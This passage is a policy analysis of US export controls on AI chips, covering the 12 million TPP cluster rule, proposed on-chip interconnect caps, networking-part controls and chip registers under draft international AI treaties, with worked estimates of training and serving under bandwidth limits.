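Nvidia had started to restrict its customers' Chinese business before the rule came out. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a reported requirement that cloud companies earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. This limit is much looser than the one BIS chose. If revenue were proportional to chips, a cloud company with 10,000 H200s could use 4,900 of them for Chinese customers, more than six times as many as the 12 million line permits without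 a license.

After BIS released the rule, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, November 17, 2026).

There are already signs of a large commercial effect. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the research firm's December 4 article, reports that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule. According to the same summary, banks have paused lending for such projects, and Nvidia has instructed its partners to stop sending AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia.

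These figures show that the rule as a whole affects investment decisions well before the February deadline, but they are a poor measure of the 12 million threshold's effect. The halted shipments were bound for countries where buyers now need a license for any quantity, and some of the delayed business may resume once companies receive licenses.

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Their authorship does not affect the rule's legal force, but BIS officials may find it harder to give companies clear answers about the linked-site test because they did not draft it.

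China responded on November 17. Its Commerce Ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson promised to "do what is necessary" to protect China's rights, according to EconoTimes.

AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese AI companies may move training to China and keep serving models from data centers abroad. The rule would encourage this split because serving is easy to divide among unlinked groups of chips below 12 million TPP, while a large training run benefits much more from having its chips in one place. A foreign data center can also be closer to users outside China.

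### Clusters in China

For that training, Chinese companies may be able to buy H200s under the January rule or use the restricted Nvidia chips that some already have. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis estimates more than 1.5 gigawatts of these restricted chips have reached China. At 2 kilowatts per chip, about the average in a GB200 rack including each chip's share of the other equipment, that would be roughly 750,000 chips. The actual number depends heavily on the mix of chip models and on what the power figure includes.

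Chinese companies can also use Huawei's chips, but none of the four counting methods sets a workable limit on those chips inside China. The executive order applied to companies under US jurisdiction. The Diffusion Rule would have counted chips that needed US licenses, and the January rule counts exports of American products. Section 744.24 can in principle apply to a Chinese data center, but only for hardware subject to US regulations.

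An Ascend 950DT has a TPP of about 8,000, so Huawei's 8,192-chip Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have an aggregate TPP of 65.5 million if built with that chip, more than five times the November line. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, which would have a combined TPP more than 1,100 times the line.

BIS claims that Ascend chips are subject to US regulations, so it could argue that section 744.24 covers these systems too. This argument, like the agency's 2025 warning about those chips, would influence a cloud company in Malaysia or Brazil much more than one in Shenzhen. US officials also have no routine right to enter a data center in China and count its chips.

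## Proposals to limit how many chips can be linked

US officials would have less need to count the chips in a foreign data center if those chips could not work together in large numbers. Since 2023, officials and researchers have considered building such a limit into exported chips. A rule could also cap the size of the scale-up domain a seller may ship, or restrict the switches and optical parts that link chips.

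### Limits built into the chip

In the same October 2023 rule that dropped the link-speed test from 3A090, BIS asked for suggestions for technical features that would keep buyers from combining many controlled chips to train large AI models with "capabilities of concern". Chips with such a feature could become exempt from 3A090 and 4A090.

As an example, BIS described a product containing up to 256 AI chips joined by fast links. The product could exchange no more than 1 gigabyte per second (GB/s) with the outside world in at least one direction. The devices inside might prove their identity to one another with cryptographic signatures, using secret keys stored in a tamper-proof part of each device. A buyer could train small or medium-sized models with such a product, but not the largest ones. BIS asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent, and asked how long they would take to develop,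 how much development would cost, and whether anyone would buy the products.

The 2022 threshold of 600 GB/s applied to all of a chip's links. The 2023 example would leave links within the group at full speed but allow almost no bandwidth between the group and anything else.

In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, published a design called the "fixed set". The manufacturer assembles a group of chips and authorises each one to use fast links only with the others in the group. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues add that the chips should test for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they find any.

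The same paper describes a more flexible design, an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip can exchange data with. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any chip that tries to connect to it. Only a trusted party, such as a regulator, can change the cap. If that party lowers it, the chips cut back their own connections. The cap could instead apply to total bandwidth.

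The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls this approach "bandwidth bottlenecking" in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). CNAS wants exporters to be able to update the limits after a sale, because developers' training methods change faster than hardware does.

It is less clear which component should enforce the limit. Cluster management software already shows how the chips are connected, but the operator could tamper with it. A switch or network adapter is harder to alter, but it has information only about the devices directly connected to it.

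O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all data that leaves a chip through its links. Two chips could then work together only if both had the right keys, and whoever issued the keys would control the size of the group. Nvidia's H100 already has circuits that encrypt traffic between the chip and the server's main processor. Chip makers have a commercial reason to extend this to the links between chips, since it would help customers protect their models from theft.

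### What a slow link would do to a training run

Suppose a company has 12,800 H100s in 50 groups of 256, and trains a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Each group has enough memory for a full copy of the model, and after every step it has to share its corrections to the parameters with the other groups. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, calculate that one set of corrections for a model with 671 billion parameters takes up 1.342 terabytes in 16-bit numbers. Under BIS's example limit, sending it takes

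1,342 GB ÷ 1 GB/s = 1,342 seconds ≈ 22 minutes

If the chips run at 40 percent utilization and each step covers 60 million tokens, the computation takes about 3 seconds per step, and the chips would be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

But the groups don't have to share corrections after every step. In a training method called DiLoCo, each group trains alone for many steps before the groups average their results. The table shows estimated training times, with and without this method, for a run of 14.8 trillion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used for V3. The estimates assume that chips are idle while data is in transit.

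| Limit on each group | Time to send one set of corrections | Whole run, sharing every step | Whole run, sharing every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (50 GB/s per chip) | 0.1 seconds | 8.8 days | 8.5 days |
| 1 GB/s | 22 minutes | 10.5 years | 16 days |
| 1 megabyte per second (MB/s) | 16 days | 10,500 years | 21 years |

A limit of 1 GB/s makes ordinary training impractically slow, but it only about doubles the length of the run if the groups share corrections every 500 steps. If the chips could also compute while sending, they would lose almost no time. The table does not account for the possibility that the model might learn less from each token because the groups' copies drift apart between exchanges.

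*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets the goal of making large training runs about 100 times slower. The limit BIS gave as an example in 2023 would slow training with DiLoCo by far less than that, while a limit of 1 MB/s would slow it by more.

Better training methods could weaken the lower limit too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites Google DeepMind research that cut communication roughly 100-fold, and concludes that fixed sets may help modestly in the near term but that their long-term use is doubtful. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

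Those models are much smaller than DeepSeek-V3, which makes them much easier to train this way. The corrections for 10 billion parameters take up 20 gigabytes, and a 1 MB/s link can carry them in under six hours. For V3, the same link would need 16 days. The startups' results therefore do not show that anyone could train a leading model under such a tight limit.

The size of the group also matters. A single group of 256 H100s could train a model like V3 in about 14 months without communicating with another group. The chips in Nvidia's GB200 rack are about 2.5 times as fast, so 256 of them could do it in less than six months at the same utilization. A cap on the number of chips therefore loosens with each new generation, which a cap on the group's aggregate TPP would avoid.

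### Serving models under the limit

Answering users' requests needs very little communication between groups of chips, because each group can hold its own copy of the model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 chips serving DeepSeek-R1 at full speed would exchange about 1.4 MB/s with systems outside the group, mostly users' text and the model's answers. Training would require roughly 100,000 times as much. A buyer could therefore, in principle, use capped chips to serve models at full speed but not to train large ones.

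The two researchers tested this on a cluster of two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers, while serving a text model sent about 10 KB/s. They then tried to evade their own monitoring with DiLoCo, sharing corrections every 500 steps. This reduced the total data sent from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each exchange still produced an easily detected burst of 150 to 200 MB/s.

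One paper concluded that a hard bandwidth limit of 1 MB/s would separate training from serving on its test cluster. That limit may be too strict for a real service, since the paper estimates that a busy group of 72 chips would exceed it. Generating one image every two seconds produced peaks of 700 KB/s on the test cluster, so a large image service would need a much higher limit.

Loading a model would also be slow. At 1 MB/s, DeepSeek-V3's parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes, would need almost eight days to load. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts, or having a trusted server inspect the model and then send it to the chips at full speed. A simpler solution is to limit data transfer in only one direction, which is all that BIS's example requires. A group of chips that could receive data quickly but send it only slowly could load a model in minutes and still be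 unable to share its corrections.

Reinforcement learning may be harder to restrict than the training runs in the table, because it consists largely of generating trial answers, which is much like serving, with a smaller amount of conventional training. Some other methods adjust only a small fraction of a model's parameters, so they send far fewer corrections. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test whether their limit would stop either kind of training. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to improve their models.

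### Security and costs to lawful users

A limit built into a chip has to withstand an owner with physical access and possibly years to attack it. CNAS warns that chip makers do not usually design commercial security features for this situation. These features would need much more protection against physical tampering before a government could rely on them in a hostile state's data center.

Another weakness of limits on linking, O'Gara and colleagues point out, is that an owner might need to compromise only a few devices, which could then carry averaged corrections between many otherwise intact groups. If each chip instead needed a license to run at all, the owner would have to defeat the protection on every chip. An owner could also try to send data by slower routes that the limit did not cover, such as through the servers' main processors.

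The adjustable cap carries a further risk because somebody can change it after the sale. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises the 2022 controls partly because manufacturers could market chips with configurable link speeds. The 2022 rule did cover chips that a buyer could reprogram to exceed the limit, so this criticism seems overstated. But an adjustable cap would include such a setting by design, and the cap's value would depend on how well the chip protected that setting.

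A fixed set avoids this problem but makes repairs difficult. If each chip fails once in 50,000 hours on average, a group of 256 loses one about every eight days, and about 40 in its first year if the owner cannot replace them. O'Gara and colleagues list how to replace chips securely as an open question. Any procedure that lets an owner add a new chip to a group could also help someone build a larger group than the rule allows.

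Limits on how many chips can be linked might harm scientists more than AI companies. A weather model spread over thousands of chips has to exchange data between them constantly, so a limit designed to stop AI training would also stop the weather model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that, as of April 2026, the literature contained no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limits would block the largest AI training runs but still permit legitimate high-performance computing.

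Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, objects to all of these mechanisms. He argues that they would raise costs for US chip makers and make foreign customers fear that Washington could shut down their computers. He also argues that US politicians would be outraged if another country did the same to products used in America. But he considers the fixed set much narrower and less controversial than chips that stop working without a new license. His objection applies more strongly to an adjustable cap, because a regulator could lower it after a company had built its business on the chips.

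Supporters reply that some buyers would otherwise get no chips at all. CNAS suggests that capped chips could go to "semitrusted" buyers in countries that might otherwise face a blanket restriction. It also suggests limiting the links of gaming cards so that manufacturers could keep selling them freely without the cards being used for large-scale training. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes an official certificate for secure chips and lists fixed sets as one feature that could help a chip qualify. The plan would keep existing controls and apply new ones only to less secure chips.

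### How soon capped chips could exist

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated limits built into chips as "speculative", its lowest category, which covers ideas with no clear path to implementation. It rated limits in external network equipment as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. For on-chip enforcement more generally, it cited an estimate of 18 months to 4 years of development, followed by another 4 years until enough of the new hardware is in use.

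The July 2026 prototype supports the more optimistic rating for external limits. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that adding monitors and limiters like theirs to an existing data center would take one engineer about two weeks. But their software runs on the operator's own machines, and they describe it as trivially easy to falsify. It could help a company show others what it is doing, but it offers little protection against cheating. They also mention a prototype by Amodo that limits bandwidth with dedicated network processors.

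Governments could begin before the final hardware is ready. In an earlier report, CNAS (2024) suggested a staged rollout in which firmware updates bring early versions of on-chip mechanisms to exported chips. This would suit buyers who have little reason to attack the chip. For China, removing a license requirement based on firmware alone would be much harder to justify.

BIS does not seem to have taken up its 2023 idea. Its January 2026 rule on H200-class chips, for example, puts no limit on link speed.

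Even a secure cap would apply only to chips whose makers have to follow US rules. Huawei would have no reason to add one to its Ascend chips. A Chinese company could therefore serve its users on capped Nvidia chips and move its Ascend chips to training, so the imports would indirectly increase its training capacity. The cap would still prevent the company from linking the imported chips into a large training cluster.

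### A threshold on the scale-up domain

A rule could instead count the chips that a manufacturer has already joined with fast links. ECCN 4A090 depends on the scores of the individual chips in a machine, not on how many there are. A machine with a single H100 is therefore covered, while one with only H20s is not, however many it has.

One option would be to add an entry for any scale-up domain above a set number of chips or a set aggregate TPP, regardless of each chip's score. The closest official precedent is BIS's example of a domain with up to 256 chips, but BIS offered it as a way to qualify for an exemption, not as a new restriction. The table uses two illustrative limits, 64 chips and 1 million TPP.

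| Scale-up domain | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Meets 4A090 now? | Over 64 chips? | Over 1 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with H20s | 8 | 18,944 | No | No | No |
| Server with H100s | 8 | 126,656 | Yes | No | No |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 2.88 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 4.79 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothetical system of H20s | 500 | 1.18 million | No | Yes | Yes |

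A domain threshold would make sense only as an addition to 4A090. If it replaced the current test, a buyer could order thousands of eight-chip H100 servers without a license. Added to the current test, it would change the result for only one system in the table, the hypothetical domain of 500 H20s. None of those chips needs a license under 3A090, but together they would have more than a third of the aggregate TPP of a GB200 rack.

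The two limits would give different results for other designs. A domain of 100 chips, each with a TPP just below 1,600, would exceed a 64-chip limit even though its aggregate TPP would be just under 160,000, not much more than that of an eight-chip H100 server. A limit on aggregate TPP would treat those two machines similarly and, unlike a 64-chip limit, would not allow more total performance as chips became faster.

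#### What smaller domains would prevent

DeepSeek trained V3 on servers with eight chips each, so even a strict limit on domain size would not have prevented the training. Such a limit would require more engineering from buyers and might lower their chips' utilization, but they could still connect servers over the scale-out network and use software to hide much of its delay.

A domain limit would restrict the serving of large models more than their training. A company limited to small domains could still serve many users at once, but each would wait longer for an answer because the links between servers are slower. A fixed set of 72 or 256 chips would have nearly the opposite effect, restricting training but leaving most serving alone. A domain limit by itself would therefore do little to slow the largest training runs.

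#### Where a domain ends

The rule would also need to set the link speed at which two chips count as part of the same domain. In CloudMatrix, each chip can send 350 GB/s to other chips in the system but only 50 GB/s to chips outside it. A threshold of 100 GB/s would separate these two networks, but 800-gigabit network adapters already on the market reach that speed. As ordinary networks get faster, whole clusters would eventually count as single domains unless BIS kept raising the threshold, as it did with the computer limits of the 1990s.

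Wiring patterns also make it harder to count linked chips. Some manufacturers arrange chips in a grid, with fast links only between neighbours. If the rule counted only direct connections, each chip would appear to belong to a tiny domain, even though data could pass from chip to chip across thousands of them. The rule would have to count every chip that data could reach over fast links, directly or through other chips.

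A buyer could also order the parts separately. CloudMatrix consists of 48 eight-chip servers joined by switches, and a supplier that shipped only the servers would be below either limit in the table. One remedy would be GAO's idea from 2000 of rating a computer by what it could become with upgrades. A server with fast external ports would then count as the largest domain those ports could support. A manufacturer could avoid the higher rating by leaving the ports off, which would make it much harder for the buyer to enlarge the domain.

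These proposals concern exported systems. A Chinese company that builds a CloudMatrix from Chinese chips for a customer in China would not need to classify it under an American domain threshold, unless the system was subject to US regulations for another reason. BIS claims that Ascend chips are subject to US regulations, but they already exceed the per-chip threshold, so a domain threshold would add almost nothing to that claim.

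### Controls on networking parts

A buyer that has enough chips still needs switches to route data between them and, over longer distances, optical transceivers. Export controls on these parts could in theory affect a cluster whether its AI chips came from Nvidia or Huawei.

One such control, ECCN 4A003.g, already covers equipment "specially designed" to combine the performance of several digital computers through external connections that carry more than 2 GB/s per link in one direction. It excludes a computer's internal wiring, passive equipment such as plain cables, and some kinds of network interface. License Exception APP lets exporters ship some computers without an individual license, but BIS's 2023 rule does not allow them to use it for 4A003.g equipment shipped separately from the computer.

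The speed threshold in 4A003.g is very low by current standards. A single 400-gigabit link carries 50 GB/s, which is 25 times the limit, and even a 25-gigabit link exceeds it. The entry's scope therefore depends mainly on the words "specially designed". An Ethernet switch that also handles a data center's storage and web traffic does not fit that description well. A switch that works only with one company's AI chips fits much better, but if it is inside a rack that the manufacturer sells as one computer, it could count as internal wiring.

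BIS could write a broader entry based on a switch chip's total bandwidth, whatever its purpose. This would be easier to apply, because manufacturers publish the figure. But it would also affect telephone companies, banks and ordinary cloud services, which buy the same switches.

#### Switch chips

The American companies Broadcom, Nvidia and Marvell design many of the fastest switch chips, and TSMC makes most of them. A Chinese cloud company that bought H200s with a license would probably want American switches to connect them, so denying it the switches could slow down its cluster or delay the cluster's completion. But BIS could get the same result more simply by putting a condition on the H200 license.

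Huawei designs its own switch chips, and SemiAnalysis's researchers believe that TSMC made the ones in CloudMatrix. If so, the most useful control on Huawei's switches is the existing foundry rule, whose presumption about advanced logic chips covers advanced switch chips as well as AI chips. The Entity List also already restricts sales of switches and other parts to Huawei. A new export control on networking parts would add little to these restrictions and matter more for Chinese companies that are not on the list.

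Without TSMC, Huawei would have to use some of SMIC's capacity for switches. This would not slow Huawei down much at present, because its main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which switch chips generally do not need. While that shortage lasts, SMIC seems to have room to make switches. If China solves its memory problem, every wafer SMIC uses for switches could mean fewer AI chips for Huawei.

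#### Optical parts

CloudMatrix uses 18 transceivers for each AI chip. If Huawei connected all 1.5 million Ascend chips expected in 2026 this way, it would need 27 million transceivers. A US ban on exporting finished transceivers to China would do little to limit Huawei's supply, because Chinese companies, including Innolight and Eoptolink, are among the world's leading makers. These companies also sell to American data centers, so China could respond by restricting its own exports.

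Some components inside transceivers are more promising targets. The fastest transceivers use lasers and signal-processing chips from a smaller group of suppliers, many of them American or Japanese. A joint US and Japanese restriction might force Chinese manufacturers to use slower components for a time. A builder could make up for this by using more transceivers per chip, which would take more power and space and lead to more failures, or it could accept slower links.

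Slower links might not cost Huawei very much. A 910C that computes one layer of a large model for 108 milliseconds at half its peak rate, and then spends 13 milliseconds sending data over CloudMatrix's links, has a utilization of about 45 percent. If export controls cut the link speed in half, the transfer would take about 26 milliseconds and utilization would be

50% × 108 ÷ (108 + 26) ≈ 40%

Huawei would lose about a tenth of its useful output, even if it did not overlap communication with computing. It could make up the loss with about 11 percent more chips. A control on networking parts would have to reduce link speeds much further to have an effect comparable to that of the memory shortage.

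## What aggregation means for governing AI by counting chips

US export rules control sales of AI chips and some of their uses in data centers. Some researchers also want governments to keep a register of the world's AI chips so they could limit AI development itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that computing power suits this purpose better than data or algorithms because training takes physical machines that use a lot of electricity, governments can restrict access to chips, and operations are easy to count.

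The most detailed plan of this kind is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that expects AI far more capable than humans to cause human extinction unless researchers first learn to control it. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, roughly a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took. Each country would have 120 days to register its larger groups of chips, with their location, type, quantity, serial numbers and links. It would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

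Because buyers can join weak chips together, a register of AI chips has to add up computing capacity. If it only counted chips, a data center with 1,000 H20s and one with 1,000 of the Blackwell chips in a GB200 rack would have identical entries, although the second has 17 times the aggregate TPP. Listing only chips above the 3A090 thresholds would leave out the H20s, yet about 6,700 H20s match the peak rate of 1,000 H100s.

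### The H100-equivalent as a unit

The usual unit is the H100-equivalent:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × speed of one chip ÷ speed of one H100

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips to H100-equivalents using their peak speed in dense 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The draft treaty instead defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 15,824.

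For most chips the definitions agree, because speed roughly halves when bit length doubles. Nvidia's GB300 is an exception. It counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents by its 8-bit speed, but as 3.8 by TPP if the register follows BIS in using the highest result at any bit length.

The difference is much larger if the register measures something other than arithmetic. Suppose a company owns 1,000 H100s, 5,000 Ascend 910Cs and 10,000 H20s. The table converts this stock to H100-equivalents by peak computing rate, memory bandwidth and useful training speed. The last column assumes that both Nvidia chips reach the 39 percent utilization DeepSeek reported for its H800s, and that the 910Cs run at the rate Sun and colleagues measured on a full supernode.

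| Chip | Number | By TPP | By memory bandwidth | By useful training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 5,000 | 3,900 | 4,800 | 1,700 |
| H20 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 11,900 | 1,500 |
| Total | 16,000 | 6,400 | 17,700 | 4,200 |

The same 16,000 chips equal between 4,200 and 17,700 H100-equivalents, depending on the metric. The H20s account for less than a quarter of the total by TPP but two thirds by memory bandwidth, which is often the better measure for serving models.

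Growth estimates also depend on the measure. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that Li (2026) describes in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

How many of one chip it takes to match another depends on the kind of work. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* estimates that Blackwell chips have a 1.5-fold advantage over H200s in training and an advantage ranging from almost nothing to fivefold in serving models. In the most favourable case SemiAnalysis tested, a GB300 rack served models up to 65 times as well as a carefully tuned H100 system, with both using 8-bit arithmetic.

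Useful training speed is probably the closest of the three to what a regulator wants to know, but it makes a poor legal unit because it changes with software. If the company's 910Cs reached the 34 percent utilization that the Shenzhen team measured, its total would rise from 4,200 to about 6,000 without any new chips. The owner would also know the true figure long before an inspector did. TPP stays the same for the life of the chip, and an inspector can work it out from the model number. TPP does not account for memory, which is a good reason to add a second limit.

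### A line at 16 H100-equivalents

The draft treaty now has both limits. It applies to any "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with an aggregate TPP above 253,184 or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the equivalent of 16 H100s. Countries would have to keep these clusters in declared facilities, under monitoring.

The memory limit addresses a criticism that Rahman, who also works at the institute, made in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Rahman described the draft as counting only computing capacity, which let owners of chips with a lot of memory hold much larger models without registering. The next table shows how many chips of each type fit under each limit.

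| Chip | Under the computing limit | Under the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 6 | 6 |
| H100 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 16 | 9 |
| Ascend 910C | 20 | 10 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 50 | 16 |
| H20 | 106 | 13 |

By computing capacity, the line falls at about 20 Ascend 910Cs:

253,184 ÷ 12,480 ≈ 20.3

Each 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so an eleventh chip exceeds the memory limit. This limit matters most for the H20, cutting the permitted number from 106 to 13. It also makes the register less dependent on disputed specifications, such as the 910C's speed. Rahman assumes a lower speed of 600 trillion operations per second, which allows 26 chips under the computing limit.

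The treaty's other task is to say which chips belong together. It treats chips as one cluster if they meet any of these conditions:

- They are in the same place.
- The links between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total.
- Their owner has networked them to perform workloads together.

Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building therefore count as a cluster even if no cable joins them. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers. It is very slow by data center standards, since each of the eight network adapters in DeepSeek's servers carried 400. CloudMatrix 384, one of the draft's examples of a covered cluster, has 19 times the computing limit and 38 times the memory limit.

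The threshold of 16 H100s comes from the draft's limits on training. At 50 percent utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, the level at which a training run requires approval, and two years to reach 10^24, the level at which it is banned. The chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would cross the threshold. Section 744.24 of the US export regulations is far less strict. Its threshold of 12 million TPP is 47 times as high and covers only computing power for companies from certain places.

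### How other proposals compare

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveys eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four set numerical thresholds. One of these, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, caps only the total operations in a training run, at 10^25. The other three, which are the draft by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, also cap a cluster's computing rate. The table converts their limits into H100-equivalents, assuming 16-bit arithmetic for the last two.

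| Proposal | License or monitoring above | Ban above | Ascend 910Cs at the lower line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 | None | 20 (10 by memory) |
| Miotti and colleagues | 101 | 10,100 | 128 |
| Aguirre | 1,010 | 101,000 | 1,280 |

Aguirre and Miotti et al. both propose requiring developers to have a license for any training run above 10^25 operations. At 50 percent utilization, a cluster just below Miotti et al.'s lower threshold would need more than six years for such a run, so the limit on clusters largely enforces the limit on training. A cluster just below Aguirre's threshold could finish in under eight months, so his scheme depends more on developers reporting what they do.

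Higher chip-count thresholds are much easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues think authorities can easily find data centers with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect searches to become quite difficult below 100. They acknowledge that their threshold of 16 would be hard to enforce and might still have to fall to 8.

### Chips a register could miss

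A register built on export control categories would omit chips like the H20. The draft treaty avoids this by setting no minimum speed for an AI chip. Its definition covers specialised AI chips and other hardware that an owner can effectively repurpose for AI. Weak chips add less to the total.

The remaining gap is chips that have not yet been assembled into clusters. Countries would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales, but only sales of more than one H100-equivalent, and six H20s together fall below that threshold. Scher and colleagues decided against registering every chip because they expect few loose ones to remain once countries have declared their clusters. This seems reasonable at the start of an agreement, but would be less so if manufacturers began to sell many small chips, so the register would need manufacturers' production figures as well as owners' declarations.

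Consumer chips are harder to govern by counting. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,300, so 48 of them would cross the computing limit. A household wouldn't own that many, but an animation studio might. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis, but note that better hardware and training over slow links could make such chips more useful to someone breaking an agreement.

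Any fixed threshold gives less protection as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given AI capability threefold each year. At that rate, the threshold would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about 0.6, or less than two RTX 4090s, to give the same protection after three years. They consider monitoring at that level morally undesirable and possibly unworkable, so their draft would also restrict research on better algorithms. That would add a heavy burden to a scheme that was attractive mainly because chips are easier to control than ideas.

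The US government can use export licenses to see roughly how many American chips went where, but those licenses don't cover chips made and sold within China, such as Ascend chips that SMIC makes for a customer in Shenzhen. Outside estimates for Huawei in 2025 range from about 200,000 to 800,000 chips. If the 600,000 chips in that gap were all 910Cs, they would amount to about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

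Under the draft, inspectors would monitor factories and follow each chip from the production of its logic dies and memory through packaging, testing and installation. Production would stop at any plant they could not monitor. Inspectors could check a factory's output of 910Cs against the number of HBM stacks it uses, since each chip contains eight. This check would not work for the Ascend 950PR if, as Epoch AI thinks, Huawei builds it without HBM.

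Koopmanschap and Barten consider factory monitoring technically sufficient because so few companies can make advanced chips. They name three HBM producers, all outside China, and say TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. The Chinese chipmakers CXMT and SMIC already weaken this argument. China's plants are still few and large enough to inspect, but inspectors would need the Chinese government's consent. Without it, a register would contain firm numbers for exported chips and estimates for Huawei's.

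The estimates are improving. Epoch AI now tracks sales by Huawei and Cambricon as well as the main American companies. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total above 15 million H100-equivalents. Most of its estimates for particular chips have a 90 percent range spanning about a factor of two, which is precise enough to compare countries but far too imprecise to reveal a missing cluster.

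### One training run across several sites

An owner could also divide a cluster among several sites, each below the threshold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. The draft treaty's definition already covers this, because chips that work together count as one cluster regardless of the distance or link speed between them, but the split might go undetected.

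Several groups have shown that training over slow links works, at least for modest models. They mostly use versions of DiLoCo, in which groups of chips combine their results only occasionally. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version developed at Google in which no group has to wait for the others. The Google team trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters with eight groups of chips, and the results matched ordinary training while using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. In their longest run, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 percent on text tests, against 70.1 percent for ordinary training. That run took about 3 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3.

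The method also works on mixed hardware. In one test the team combined two types of Google chip, and the slowest group ran 18 percent slower than the fastest, with no clear loss of quality. This matters for a chip register because old, weak and unlisted chips could contribute to a run alongside new ones.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a larger test of the same method, in which a 12-billion-parameter model was trained on chips in four regions of the United States. The links between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, well under the treaty's figure of 25, and the model again matched one trained at a single site.

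The largest published example in Rahman's review is Covenant-72B, with 72.7 billion parameters. Its developers trained it over the internet with 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's total. The chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing, and the model matched Llama-2-70B, a leading open model of 2023.

However, chips can stay busy and still do less useful work when they are split among sites. Copies of a model that train separately diverge, and some of the work cancels out when the sites combine them. In Rahman's simulations, chips split between two sites produced about 80 percent as much useful output as the same chips in one cluster. The figure fell to 37 percent with 34 sites and 15 percent with 625. Rahman concludes that a determined developer could still exceed every current or proposed training threshold with small unregistered sites, but at steeply rising cost.

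The numbers for many sites are uncertain. The experiments behind them used models of at most 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies, and the simulations extrapolate those results to up to 250 times as many copies. Nobody has published a run near the scale of today's leading models.

For a country with weak chips, dividing a system among sites multiplies the number of extra chips it already needs. A developer needs roughly two to four Ascend 910Cs to do the work of one Nvidia chip. If dividing the system among 34 sites cut its output to 37 percent, the developer would need between 5 and 11. Huawei's customers can hardly spare that many while the supply of memory limits chip production.

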